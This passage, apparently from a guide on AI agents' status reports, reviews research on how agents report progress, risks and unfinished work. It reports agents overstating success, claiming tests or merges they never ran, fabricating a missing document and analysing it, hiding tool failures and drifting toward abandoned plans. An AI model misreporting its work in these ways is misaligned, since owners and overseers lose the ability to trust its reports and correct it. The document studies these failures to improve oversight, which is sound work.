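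Real conversations don't always reach each stage at the point a researcher wants to test, so Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks with fixed histories. In one, the agent has to move a meeting and then notify the participants. Once the meeting has been moved, the agent should report that work remains. For six of the seven models in the main test, accuracy before completion was 29 to 89 percentage points lower than at completion. In most of the failures on these tasks, the agent left out the report or went straight on to the next action, and only a small share involved wrong tags.

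Simple fixes didn't close the gap. Telling the model the true stage made little difference, a reminder at the end of the prompt gained at most 9.3 points, and turning on extended reasoning mostly replaced one kind of failure with another. The models did much better when a duty applied only to their final reply, fulfilling it 99% of the time. This suggests having the software start the status report as a separate task on a fixed date, rather than relying on the agent to remember it during other work. That change wouldn't fix the wrong tags on τ²-bench, where the models did report.

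False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The import licence is a similar case. The agent has sent the application and can do nothing more, so it may well count the job as finished, although the firm still has no licence.

These were short tasks with one-word reports, and a full status report gives an agent more room to explain itself. Still, the owner shouldn't rely on the agent's own sense of progress when other records exist. *EffGen* (2026), a system for running agents on small models, has the software calculate progress instead:

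progress = (work completed + half of the work in progress) ÷ all work

It projects the finishing time from the average speed so far, and marks it as unknown until progress reaches 10%. The weights can make this projection misleading. Suppose the furniture maker's agent has ten equally weighted jobs, of which eight are complete and two, including the licence, are in progress. The formula gives 90% progress. If that took 12 weeks, it predicts that the rest will take about nine days, however long the licensing authority plans to take.

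A percentage is therefore a poor summary of unfinished work. For each open item, the owner needs to know its current state according to the supplier, the warehouse or the authority, what the next step is, and who has to take it.

### Checked, inferred and never checked

A claim is *checked* if somebody compared it with something that could have shown it to be false, *inferred* if the agent concluded it from other facts, and *unchecked* otherwise. "The timber is fine" could mean that an inspector examined it, that no customer has complained, or that the agent has no reason to think otherwise.

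Agents often treat what they have inferred as if they had checked it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that had to return an item to an online shop. The researchers made the website return a false success message. The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the message as proof and finished without looking at the order status. A purchasing agent that reports a cancelled order because the cancellation page displayed "thank you" makes the same mistake.

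Even a real check may be weak evidence that the work is correct if the agent designed it. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents built software in stages and wrote their own tests. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests, and the figure fell to 24.5% after a failed stage. Within the same tasks and stages, work that failed the agent's own test passed the hidden tests almost as often (47.9%) as work that passed it (52.9%).

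Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, give a likely reason. They had nine models work through chains of dependent programming jobs, and found that the tests an agent writes repeat its misreading of the instructions. In successful runs, agents more often compared their work with something independent. In one job, two agents made the same unrequested upgrade, which changed how the program handled certain web requests. Only the agent that compared the result with the original program noticed and reversed the upgrade.

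Agents also dismissed warning signs. One found an invalid value where the documentation required a zero, accepted it because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. A report should include such evidence even when the agent judges it harmless, because next quarter's work will build on this quarter's. In the same benchmark, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Some of that difference must arise because hard tasks are hard throughout, and Zeng and colleagues haven't yet run the experiment that would separate this from the effect of building on failed work.

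So when an agent reports that something was checked, it should say who checked it, against what, and when. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wants every claim to carry a "receipt", a link to the specific evidence behind it. Sánchez gave six leading models questions about invented financial documents. They answered 83% to 89% correctly when the folder held only the relevant files, and 68% to 81% when it held everything. With a receipt, the owner can open the delivery note and count the boards, but won't learn of a second delivery note that the agent never found.

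### What an entry on a risk needs

An owner can act on a risk entry that names the event, its likelihood, its size, its earliest sign, and who can do something about it. An entry such as "There may be supply problems" is too vague to act on, because it is true of every firm in every quarter.

The report should describe each risk as an event specific enough that the owner can tell later whether it happened, such as "the authority refuses the import licence before the end of June". The likelihood needs the same end date, since a 5% chance per month is about 14% over a quarter. The size should be the loss if the event happens, not that loss multiplied by the likelihood. A 5% chance of losing $100,000 and a certain loss of $5,000 have the same average, but only the first could close the workshop.

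The earliest sign is the easiest part to forget. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs, reports that failures typically begin early and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover. For the licence, this sign might be a letter asking for more documents. By the time a refusal arrives, it may be too late to order other timber.

The last item should name a person and a deadline. If only the owner can sign the backup order and the sawmill needs six weeks, the entry has to give the last date for signing. The agent should also point out risks that would occur together. If the licence falls through and the workshops stand idle, the firm will need less timber, so it may also have to pay $14,000 to leave the 12-month contract.

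### Near misses and doubtful instructions

Suppose that in week ten the agent typed an order for 1,000 boards instead of 100, and the bank refused the payment because it exceeded a limit. The firm lost nothing, and the error would not appear in any list of holdings, commitments or side effects, but the owner might be about to raise the payment limit.

A near miss can also happen inside the agent's instructions. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, counts a near miss when the agent doing the work has lost a restriction on its authority but hasn't yet broken it. With a model configuration labelled Sol, at least a third of the runs were near misses under every team structure tested, although unauthorised actions never exceeded 1.5%. In many runs, the agent had lost a restriction but hadn't had occasion to break it, so an owner who saw only the rate of unauthorised actions would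 wrongly think that the restrictions were working.

The entry should therefore explain what stopped the harm and whether it would do so again. A bank limit probably would, but a supplier's clerk who happened to phone about the odd quantity might be away next time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for reporting channels that take little effort to use, and for treating near misses as information about the health of the whole system.

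The report should also say where the agent was unsure what its instructions meant. For example, the furniture maker's agent must ask before dropping "any current supplier", which may or may not include suppliers the agent added itself. The agent should quote the phrase, give the readings it considered, and say which one it followed. If the other reading would have changed nothing, one line is enough.

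A more serious doubt is whether the goal can be reached. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that agents rarely recognise an unachievable goal and almost never give up on an achievable one. An agent's silence about the target is therefore poor evidence that the target is realistic. If the agent does warn that another 10% cut is impossible, the owner should take the warning seriously.

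### Whether numerical probabilities help

Models often greatly overestimate their own chances of success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical problems that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that were valid and still open, it predicted an average 61.7% chance of success but solved only nine (10.3%).

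The model's forecasts were much better at ranking the problems than at estimating the chance of solving each one. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Forecasting 10% for every problem would have been far more accurate on average, but it wouldn't have shown which problems to try first.

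The model also chose the problems, which probably made its overconfidence look worse, because it would tend to choose the ones where it overrated its chances. A purchasing agent's plan has the same bias, because it lists the savings the agent thinks it can get and leaves out the ones it doubted.

Forecasts made partway through a job can be even less useful. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models report their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. The halfway forecasts barely distinguished runs that would succeed from those that would fail, which seems to be mainly because agents kept abandoning one line of search for another. Forecasts at the end of a run distinguished them well but were still too high. In coding tasks, where actions leave lasting changes, the halfway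 forecasts were more informative. Purchasing is probably more like coding, since an agent can't abandon a signed contract as easily as a web search.

Not all newer models are overconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could identify the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and stated an average confidence of 14.9%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time and stated an average of 43%. But good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared models that check texts for false statements. Among its main group of models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model only 15%.

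Telling agents to look for bugs before they estimate whether code will work can make their estimates more accurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished code and predicted 77% success when the true rate was 22%. In one case, an ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in a one-line fix, while a reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still drop the data and gave the fix 25%. The fix failed. Bug-hunting cost about twice as much, however, and for the GPT model it only lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, which simple arithmetic could have done. Training may eventually work better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding agents for accurate confidence at each step can make their confidence a reliable early signal.

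Most of this evidence is about whether a model will succeed at its own task. A licensing authority's decision is a different kind of event, and the agent's forecast of it could be too high or too low. I'd still ask for a numerical probability, because "unlikely" can't be ranked, or scored afterwards. The report should give the basis for the number and show how the agent's earlier forecasts turned out, although at a few forecasts a quarter, a useful record will take years to build. The owner shouldn't put the number straight into the value-of-information formula as if it were a measured frequency.

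For large risks, the agent can add the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose backup timber costs an extra $8,000 and would prevent the whole $100,000 loss if the authority refused the licence. The timber is worth buying, on average, if the chance of refusal is above 8%, and the agent estimates that chance at 5%. An owner who sees both figures knows that a small error in the estimate would reverse the advice, and may want to phone the authority before deciding.

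### What the agent intends to do

A statement of intentions covers what the agent plans to do, what powers and money it wants, which steps can't be undone, under what conditions it will stop and ask, and what happens if its mandate ends now.

Agents often depart from the actions they list in their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to carry out plans the models had written themselves. The models completed the steps in the declared order, with extra steps allowed in between, in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. They followed longer plans less often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of its shortest plans and 6% of those with more than ten steps. Larger models may follow their plans more closely, and abandoning a bad plan can be sensible, but an owner who approves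 a plan shouldn't assume that the agent will carry out the listed steps.

When the agent asks for money, it should separate what the firm already owes from what the owner can still refuse. If it asks for $170,000, for example, it should say that about $22,000 of that is for timber the firm must buy under the existing contract. When it asks for authority, it should name the step that requires it. An owner can judge "authority to sign one six-month glue contract for up to $6,000" more easily than "authority to sign longer contracts."

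Stopping conditions depend on the agent remembering to apply them weeks later. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested this in a simulated week in which agents had to carry out 81 delayed tasks, such as booking an appointment when a slot opened, alongside ordinary activities. The best score, which takes into account both missed tasks and actions taken at the wrong time, was 65.1%. When agents had to check a source such as email to see the cue, the best setup caught 15.8% of the cues. The models are older than today's, but *TriggerBench* (2026) also found that models miss more of these cues when other tasks arrive at the same moment. The licensing authority's letter could easily arrive on a morning with six late deliveries, and the agent might then miss it.

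For each condition, the report should name the trigger, where it will show up, and who or what is watching for it. A payment limit at the bank, for example, doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

The last part should explain what happens if the mandate ends now, so that the owner doesn't renew just because stopping sounds complicated. It should list what will continue without the agent, what will stop, and what somebody must do in the first week. If an agent exaggerates how hard it is to replace, the owner may struggle to dispute it, so each item should point to a contract, a scheduled job or a date that the owner can look up.

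### Approving a goal and approving the steps

If the owner approves the goal of keeping costs down, the agent may choose any means within its limits. It can then respond when prices move, but the owner may dislike what it does. Approving specific steps prevents some of those surprises, but the agent has to ask more questions whenever the plan goes out of date. For example, approval to buy 600 boards from a named sawmill at no more than $9 each by 1 March does not cover 800 boards or another sawmill.

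If a report lists a goal and ten steps above a single "renew" button, it is unclear whether renewal approves the goal, the steps or both. The owner may think the steps are only examples, while the agent can reasonably read the renewal as permission for all ten. Under ordinary agency law, that belief might give a human agent actual authority. Or the owner may think the list is complete, while the agent treats it as a sample.

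Approval of the goal can cover routine purchases, while the agent asks the owner separately about any step that is hard to undo, uses a new power or commits the firm beyond the next quarter. Each separate approval needs a maximum price and an expiry date, and the owner must be able to refuse a request without ending the agent's mandate.

Software can hold the agent to what the owner approved. When Oota and colleagues replaced the general-purpose program running their agents with programs that enforced the type of plan, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on coding tasks. Some of those programs let the agent revise the remaining steps. A purchasing system could also allow such revisions for routine orders and lock the steps that need the owner's consent.

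### The furniture maker's version

With some more invented detail, the agent's account of unfinished work could read:

| Open item | State, and how the agent knows | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 of orders | Not yet delivered; checked today against suppliers' confirmations | Warehouse signs for them within 30 days |
| Import licence | Under review; checked yesterday on the authority's website | Authority decides; no fixed date |
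| Timber bought since week 5 | Quality unchecked | Owner decides whether to pay for an inspection |
| Old supplier's missing notice | No formal claim; agent infers from one angry email that a claim may follow | Owner phones the supplier |

The risks follow from these items:

| Event next quarter | Likelihood and basis | Loss if it happens | Earliest sign | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority refuses the licence | 5%; a guess, with no similar cases to go by | $100,000 | A request for more documents | Owner, by ordering backup timber before week 3 |
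| Uninspected timber proves defective | 10%; a guess | Up to $160,000 if the agent keeps buying it | Boards that fail inspection | Owner, by paying $1,000 for an inspection now |
| Old supplier claims for the missing notice | 25%; based on the email | $8,000 | A lawyer's letter | Owner, by offering a settlement |
| Marketplace adds a fee | 60%; the site is reviewing its prices | $500 | Notice of new terms | Agent, by closing the account |

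For the next quarter, the agent proposes to keep costs at their current level per usable board, on a budget of $170,000. The owner can approve that goal and still refuse any of these steps:

| Step needing its own approval | What it requires | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the timber in stock and restart regular inspections | $1,000 now, then the usual fees | Yes, apart from the fees |
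| Order backup timber | $8,000 above the normal price | No, once the sawmill has cut it |
| Send drawings of a new chair to two suppliers for quotes | Permission to share designs | No |
| Close the credit line | Owner's signature | Perhaps; the lender could refuse to reopen it |

If more than 4% of boards fail inspection, or if the licensing authority asks for documents or refuses the licence, the agent will stop buying the affected timber and ask the owner how to proceed. The inspector will write to the owner directly. The licensing authority has only the agent's email address, so the agent asks the owner to give the authority a second address at the firm. Until the owner does, only the agent would see any letter about the licence. The bank will block any single payment above $10,000 until the owner approves it.

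If the mandate ends today, the $15,000 of orders will still arrive and the timber contract will still run. The glue job will place an order every month until somebody cancels the job. If the licensing authority still has no other address, the owner's first task would be to give it one.

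## What agents' reports leave out, as measured

The purchasing agent is hypothetical, but researchers have compared thousands of real agents' reports with logs of what the agents did. Almost all of these reports come from programming, where software logs every action an agent takes and some developers publish the logs. A coding agent's final message is shorter than a quarterly status report but serves a similar purpose, because the user reads it to decide whether to accept the work and what the agent should do next.

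Some researchers measured how much of the work a report covers, and others checked whether its claims are true. The two-line report would score well on accuracy but very poorly on coverage.

### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real work with coding agents. The sessions contain 355,942 logged actions, such as opening a file or running a command. For each session, they matched the claims in the agent's final message to the actions in the log and calculated:

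omission = 1 − (actions that some claim matches ÷ all actions in the log)

In the 5,115 sessions that had both a usable report and a log, the average report omitted 90.6% of the agent's actions.

This result sounds worse than it is, partly because each claim could match only one action. "Updated all twelve files" counted as one action even if the agent made twelve edits. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A four-claim report on a 59-action session can cover at most 7% of the actions, however honest and well written it is.

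Most of the missing actions also belong only in the log. A coding agent opens files and searches for text much as the purchasing agent compares prices, and few users want to hear about each search. Counting actions can even give the worse report the better score. Suppose ten of the purchasing agent's 1,000 actions matter to the owner. A report on exactly those ten has an omission score of 0.99, while one that lists 900 price comparisons and leaves out the credit line scores 0.10.

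A better measure would count only actions the user would want to know about. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched the logs for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and found 1,148, or 0.3% of all actions. A principal would learn more from the share of those commands that the reports mentioned than from the 9.4% figure.

In their results, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. An owner deciding on renewal therefore can't treat a thin report as a sign of trouble or take much reassurance from a slightly fuller one.

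### Drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. They turned the plan, the log and the report into lists of steps. They then counted the steps that two lists share in the same order, allowing other steps in between:

divergence = 1 − (steps shared by plan and log ÷ steps in the plan)

drift = (steps shared by report and plan − steps shared by report and log) ÷ steps in the report

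Suppose the purchasing agent plans to get quotes, inspect samples, place an order and pay. It skips the inspection but does the rest. Its report mentions the quotes, the inspection and the order. The agent did three of the four planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so drift is (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33. Positive drift means the report resembles the plan more than the work.

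Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average. In the 2,327 sessions with all three lists, the median drift of reports towards the plan was exactly zero, but drift rose with the agent's divergence from its plan (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log when agents followed their plans, but tended to match the abandoned plan when they didn't.

The measure is crude because it sorts all steps into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and a report with four claims can produce only a few different scores. It also does not capture intent. Still, the pattern is awkward for a principal who approved a plan last quarter, because a report that resembles the plan gives them little reason to look further.

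### What a reader can recover

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions by asking questions. Its test, CTXGAP, follows a coding agent through 37 real bug reports from Python projects. The agent investigates each bug, fixes it, tests the fix and assesses the remaining risk, reporting to the user after each stage.

A model then picked facts from the full record, such as a failed attempt or an unresolved risk, and wrote a question about each. Fresh copies of a model answered the same 4,799 questions from different material. Another model graded the answers, giving half marks for partly correct ones.

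| What the reader had | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

When Xu and colleagues asked the agent itself the questions, it scored 93.6%. The agent could have told the user nearly everything, but the user would have had to know what to ask, as Mrs Montgomery would have with her doctor.

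The gap remained even when the agent's work succeeded. Hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed 30 of the bugs. At the last stage of those tasks, readers scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the record, although the user had just told the agent to assess the remaining risk. While working on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent found that some sites could crash when someone changed their password and then visited from another device, but its progress reports didn't convey this.

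Many of the questions concern details a supervisor doesn't need, such as the names of test scripts. Xu and colleagues therefore had two models independently judge which of 200 questions mattered for a supervisor's decisions. On the 125 questions both judged relevant, readers scored 55.3% using the reports and 91.4% using the record. This 36-point gap is only slightly smaller than the overall gap of 41 points.

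The main weakness of this result is that no human supervisor judged that relevance. The full record was also bound to do well, since all the questions came from it. But when a different model wrote, answered and graded a second set of questions, the gap was 40 points, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one particular model.

### Mentioned, but too vaguely to use

Two people examined 195 of the facts that readers couldn't recover from the reports. One estimated that the reports mentioned 55% of such facts without enough detail to answer the question, and left out 42% entirely. The other estimated 59% and 34%. In one case, the agent wrote that it had run a test with a fake version of a database program, but didn't explain that it had written two test scripts or what each was for.

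These results support treating a vague mention as an omission. When Xu and colleagues added another brief mention of the fact to 99 such reports, the readers did no better. Supporting detail raised scores by 19 points compared with the mention alone, though the model that added the detail had seen the correct answers. For the furniture maker, "supplier terms updated" would mention the 12-month contract, but the owner needs its length, the $90,000 minimum and the cost of leaving.

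Reports can improve without getting longer. At 129 points in the tasks, a model with the full record rewrote the agent's reports at about the same total length. The originals scored 67.2% and the rewrites 75.5%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 52.0%, which was scored on a different basis. Rewrites aimed at the kinds of fact that reports usually omit scored about the same, at 75.7%. The gain seems to come from writing with the whole record at hand, which an agent can do by drafting its status report from the log.

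Another test kept the original reports and added a summary. Xu and colleagues looked at facts that a reader couldn't infer from anything else:

| Summary added to the reports | Score on those facts | Typical length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | – |
| Ordinary summary | 3.1% | 1,600 |
| Summary with a fixed structure | 28.1% | 3,200 |
| Summary aimed at the facts usually omitted | 60.2% | 5,700 |
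| The same, but about as short as the ordinary one | 11.0% | 1,500 |

This is the best evidence so far for giving an agent fixed headings. An ordinary request for a summary recovered almost none of these facts. The last row suggests that much of the benefit came from the extra length, but the short targeted summary still recovered over three times as much as the ordinary one. (The two targeted rows cover slightly fewer tasks than the others.)

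### Claims that the records don't support

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were false, but their method failed when they checked it. They had a model decide whether the log supported each claim, then judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human reader accepted 36%. Agreement between the two, corrected for chance, was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce.

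In most of the disagreements, the model's verdict favoured the agent. In one session the agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another it said it had created a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action. Because the model was so lenient, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion from its estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The same model did about half of the matching behind the omission figure, so the reports may mention less than the measured 9.4% of actions.

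In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had one researcher check 435 reports from SWE-chat against the records and another verify the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could establish. At least one such claim appeared in 162 reports (37.24%), and 57 had three or more.

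They identified four kinds of unfaithful claim by studying a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

| Kind of claim | Share | What it could look like at the furniture firm |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "The supplier change is complete", although the old standing order is still running |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent counts 14 deliveries when ten arrived |
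| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blames damp storage for cracked boards without checking |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "The boards passed inspection", based on the certificate for an earlier batch |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories.)

The agents had often done real work before making these claims. In one session the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". In another, it announced that a website was "deployed and healthy" after a health check on the previous version. A principal who spot-checked the tests or the health check would have found that the agent had run them.

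The 37.24% figure needs careful interpretation because an unsupported claim may be true, and SWE-chat covers early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions. The shares in the table include only mistakes that users noticed. Yang and colleagues used the same collection as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence about agents in general.

Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report against the log for the four kinds of error. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked the same model to find them. But the detector checks only the claims a report makes, so it would find little to question in the purchasing agent's two lines. Finding what a report omits seems much harder, judging by the low scores on AgentMonBench.

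### Reports of complete success

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents for tasks such as translating scientific papers or repairing software. They let the builders practise on a few sample cases, then tested the finished agents on cases the builders hadn't seen.

The researchers compared 61 of the builders' final reports with the records and found nine that claimed completion when the records contradicted it. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. Nine is a small number, and AI agents did the first round of labelling, though the researchers reviewed the labels. But the pattern fits Yang and colleagues' finding that overstated success is the most common error. An owner with time to check only a few entries should probably start with the ones marked complete.

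A report can also match its records and still mislead. Eleven of the products scored at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones, so a builder that accurately reported its sample score would have given a false impression of how well its product worked. The purchasing agent could make a similar mistake by projecting a whole year's savings from one introductory price.

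### When something goes wrong

Real sessions show what agents report when most of the work succeeds. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, looked at what they report when the work can't succeed. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool was broken or missing, or the necessary information wasn't there, and checked whether the agent told the user. Their term "upward deception" covers any case in which:

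success according to the final report > success according to the actions taken

Each side is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

| Problem | Average share of runs in which the agent didn't report it |
|---|---|
| The file wouldn't open | 62.5% |
| The file lacked the information | 76.4% |
| The file wouldn't open, and the agent used a similar one | 53.6% |
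| The agent had no way to download a document | 72.1% |
| The document didn't exist | 60.7% |

When the document didn't exist, agents made one up in 45% of runs and saved it under the requested filename. Some then analysed the made-up document as if they had downloaded it.

All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to today's models. GPT-5 graded every answer, including its own. Because every task contained an obstacle, the figures cover only what agents reported after a failure and don't measure how often ordinary reports mislead.

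The experiments on causes are probably more durable. Many of the tasks required the answer in a set format, such as multiple choice. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. A fixed heading in a status report, such as "share of boards that passed inspection", may likewise push an agent to supply a number even if nobody inspected any boards. Every heading should therefore allow "not done" and "unknown" as answers.

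Telling the same models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but unreported failures still ranged from 25% to 50%. In a 2026 presentation of the study, Guo and colleagues added a separate tool for reporting failures. Unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when a file wouldn't open, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the agent couldn't download a document.

One possible reason for the difference is that the download tasks had a second part. An agent that couldn't get the document could move on to analysing it and report on the analysis. When the researchers removed the second part, the three models reported somewhat more of the failures. A purchasing agent has hundreds of later jobs to move on to, so its report in week twelve could easily omit a failure from week two.

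### What users notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities. Using a model, they identified 6,623 descriptions of agents failing to carry out a task as the user expected. In 17.3% of these, the agent had given a false account of something, most often by reporting an action it hadn't taken. Users complained more often (29%) about agents that ran on without making progress, cost too much or stopped early.

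The 17.3% is a share of complaints, not of reports. People post about failures they find striking. The model that sorted the posts was tuned to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of what human readers found. Users also can't complain about failures they don't discover, which is a larger problem.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. At the start, only 36 could describe a specific failure, but users recognised many more when shown written scenarios. Thirteen of 16 had encountered an agent that was excessively flattering or apologetic, although nobody had brought it up unprompted. The types of failure they rated most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice.

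Those ratings are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people judged each type. But they suggest that asking an owner "has the agent ever left out anything important?" is a poor way to find out. Some users have stopped relying on the agent's account altogether. One now always reviews the code changes themselves.

### How human project managers compare

People also write optimistic reports. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed software project managers about their own reports. They found that managers biased status reports about 60% of the time, and that the bias was twice as likely to make a project look better as worse.

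Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009), in *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, studied the relationship between project managers and the executives they report to. They linked selective reporting, especially when it was optimistic, to worse project performance.

The 60% and 37.24% figures don't show that agents are more honest, because managers estimated their own bias, whereas Yang and colleagues checked individual claims against logs. The direction of the errors is easier to compare. Both managers and agents exaggerate success more often than they understate it, although some do the opposite, as GPT-6 Astra does when it reports an earlier stage than the task has reached.

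Human subordinates and AI agents probably have different motives for hiding bad news. Guo and colleagues cite research on human subordinates who do it to protect their image or avoid punishment. An agent has no career to protect, but its training may have rewarded the same behaviour. An owner can also learn what a human buyer is doing from other people, such as a colleague in the warehouse who mentions the new supplier. When an agent works alone through websites and email, the owner has fewer people to ask.

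### Why reports come out this way

Training is the most common explanation. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), a paper on the OpenAI method described below, suggests that reinforcement learning can accidentally reward a model for misrepresenting what it did. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts, so if the grader sees only a polished answer, a model that admits skipping a step can score lower than one that hides it.

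Some evidence suggests that confident language sways graders. Yang and colleagues cite research in which model judges relied on confident closing language. They also describe a model that simulated the computer systems agents work in and learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores but not its accuracy. These results make it plausible that training caused the reports in SWE-chat, but neither shows that it did.

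Brevity must explain part of the omission, since four claims can't describe 59 actions. But the rewritten reports in CTXGAP conveyed more in the same space, so agents also seem to choose badly what to include.

At least in short tasks, agents' reports can leave out information that the agents still have. The agent in CTXGAP could answer 93.6% of the questions when Xu and colleagues asked it directly, so it still had most of the information when it wrote the reports. Yet the number of facts that readers couldn't recover from those reports rose from about 9 after the first stage to 22 after the fourth, and 19 of those 22 came from earlier stages. An agent that works for three months may leave out facts it still has and also forget others, because its early records may no longer be in memory.

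Guo and colleagues add that the signs of failure may be too weak. An agent often learns that a tool has failed from one line of text among hundreds, and it may treat the error as a glitch and continue. If weak signs are the problem, the software could help by keeping a list of errors that the agent must explain before submitting its report.

### Training agents to be candid

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to train models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. When asked, the model follows its main answer with a second text, called a confession. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, regardless of the main answer's reward.

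Suppose training gives the purchasing agent 10 points for cutting costs and 5 for an honest account. If one grader scores a single report, the agent might lose some of the 10 by admitting that it skipped inspections. If it keeps the 10 whatever it admits, hiding the skipped inspections gains it nothing and could lose it the 5.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), four of the OpenAI researchers compare this arrangement to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. The model is rewarded for confessing and keeps whatever it gained by misbehaving. They hypothesize that this makes the confession harder to game than the main answer.

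Early results are encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026), a paper on a related method, reports that models trained to confess rarely failed to admit misbehaviour. It also describes Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions and made them more likely to admit to hidden goals. Researchers at Anthropic found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary chat can improve its reports about itself.

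These methods change the model that does the work, which could make it less capable. Split Personality Training avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights. The software switches these on only after the main work, so training them can't affect how the model does its job. An owner could get a second account of the quarter from such a reporter, although both accounts would come from essentially the same model.

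Training in one situation may not carry over to another. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically to be less deceptive, and Guo and colleagues think this explains its perfect score when a document didn't exist. But when a file wouldn't open, GPT-5 failed to tell the user 62.5% of the time.

Confessions would also cover only part of a status report. They are meant for broken instructions and shortcuts, so they might reveal the dropped supplier and the skipped inspections. They might leave out the pending import licence, which is nobody's fault, and the 12-month contract, which an agent could reasonably think is nobody's fault either. To learn about those, the owner would also have to ask about commitments and unfinished work.

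Training that punishes only false statements could make omissions worse because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the easiest way to avoid a false claim is to claim less, and the two-line report would earn full marks. They propose testing a grader on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one so cautious that it withdraws claims of real achievements. The grader should give all three the same mark for the work but rate the faithful one highest as a report. They also warn that models trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Nobody has yet shown that their proposal makes reports more faithful without slowing the work down.

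### Promises, money and months

Most of this evidence comes from coding. SWE-chat, CTXGAP and AgentSWE are all about software, and most of the Reddit posts come from communities where coding is a major use. Guo and colleagues set tasks in fields such as medicine and law, but these were short jobs with files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a collection outside coding and rejected one because it recorded the agent's clicks but none of its words.

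Coding agents seldom borrow money or sign 12-month contracts, and they rarely cause an outsider to lose a weekly delivery run. Their sessions are also short. Reporting on 59 actions is much easier than reporting on a quarter in which the agent's early reasoning has disappeared and another firm is relying on a promise it made in week two.

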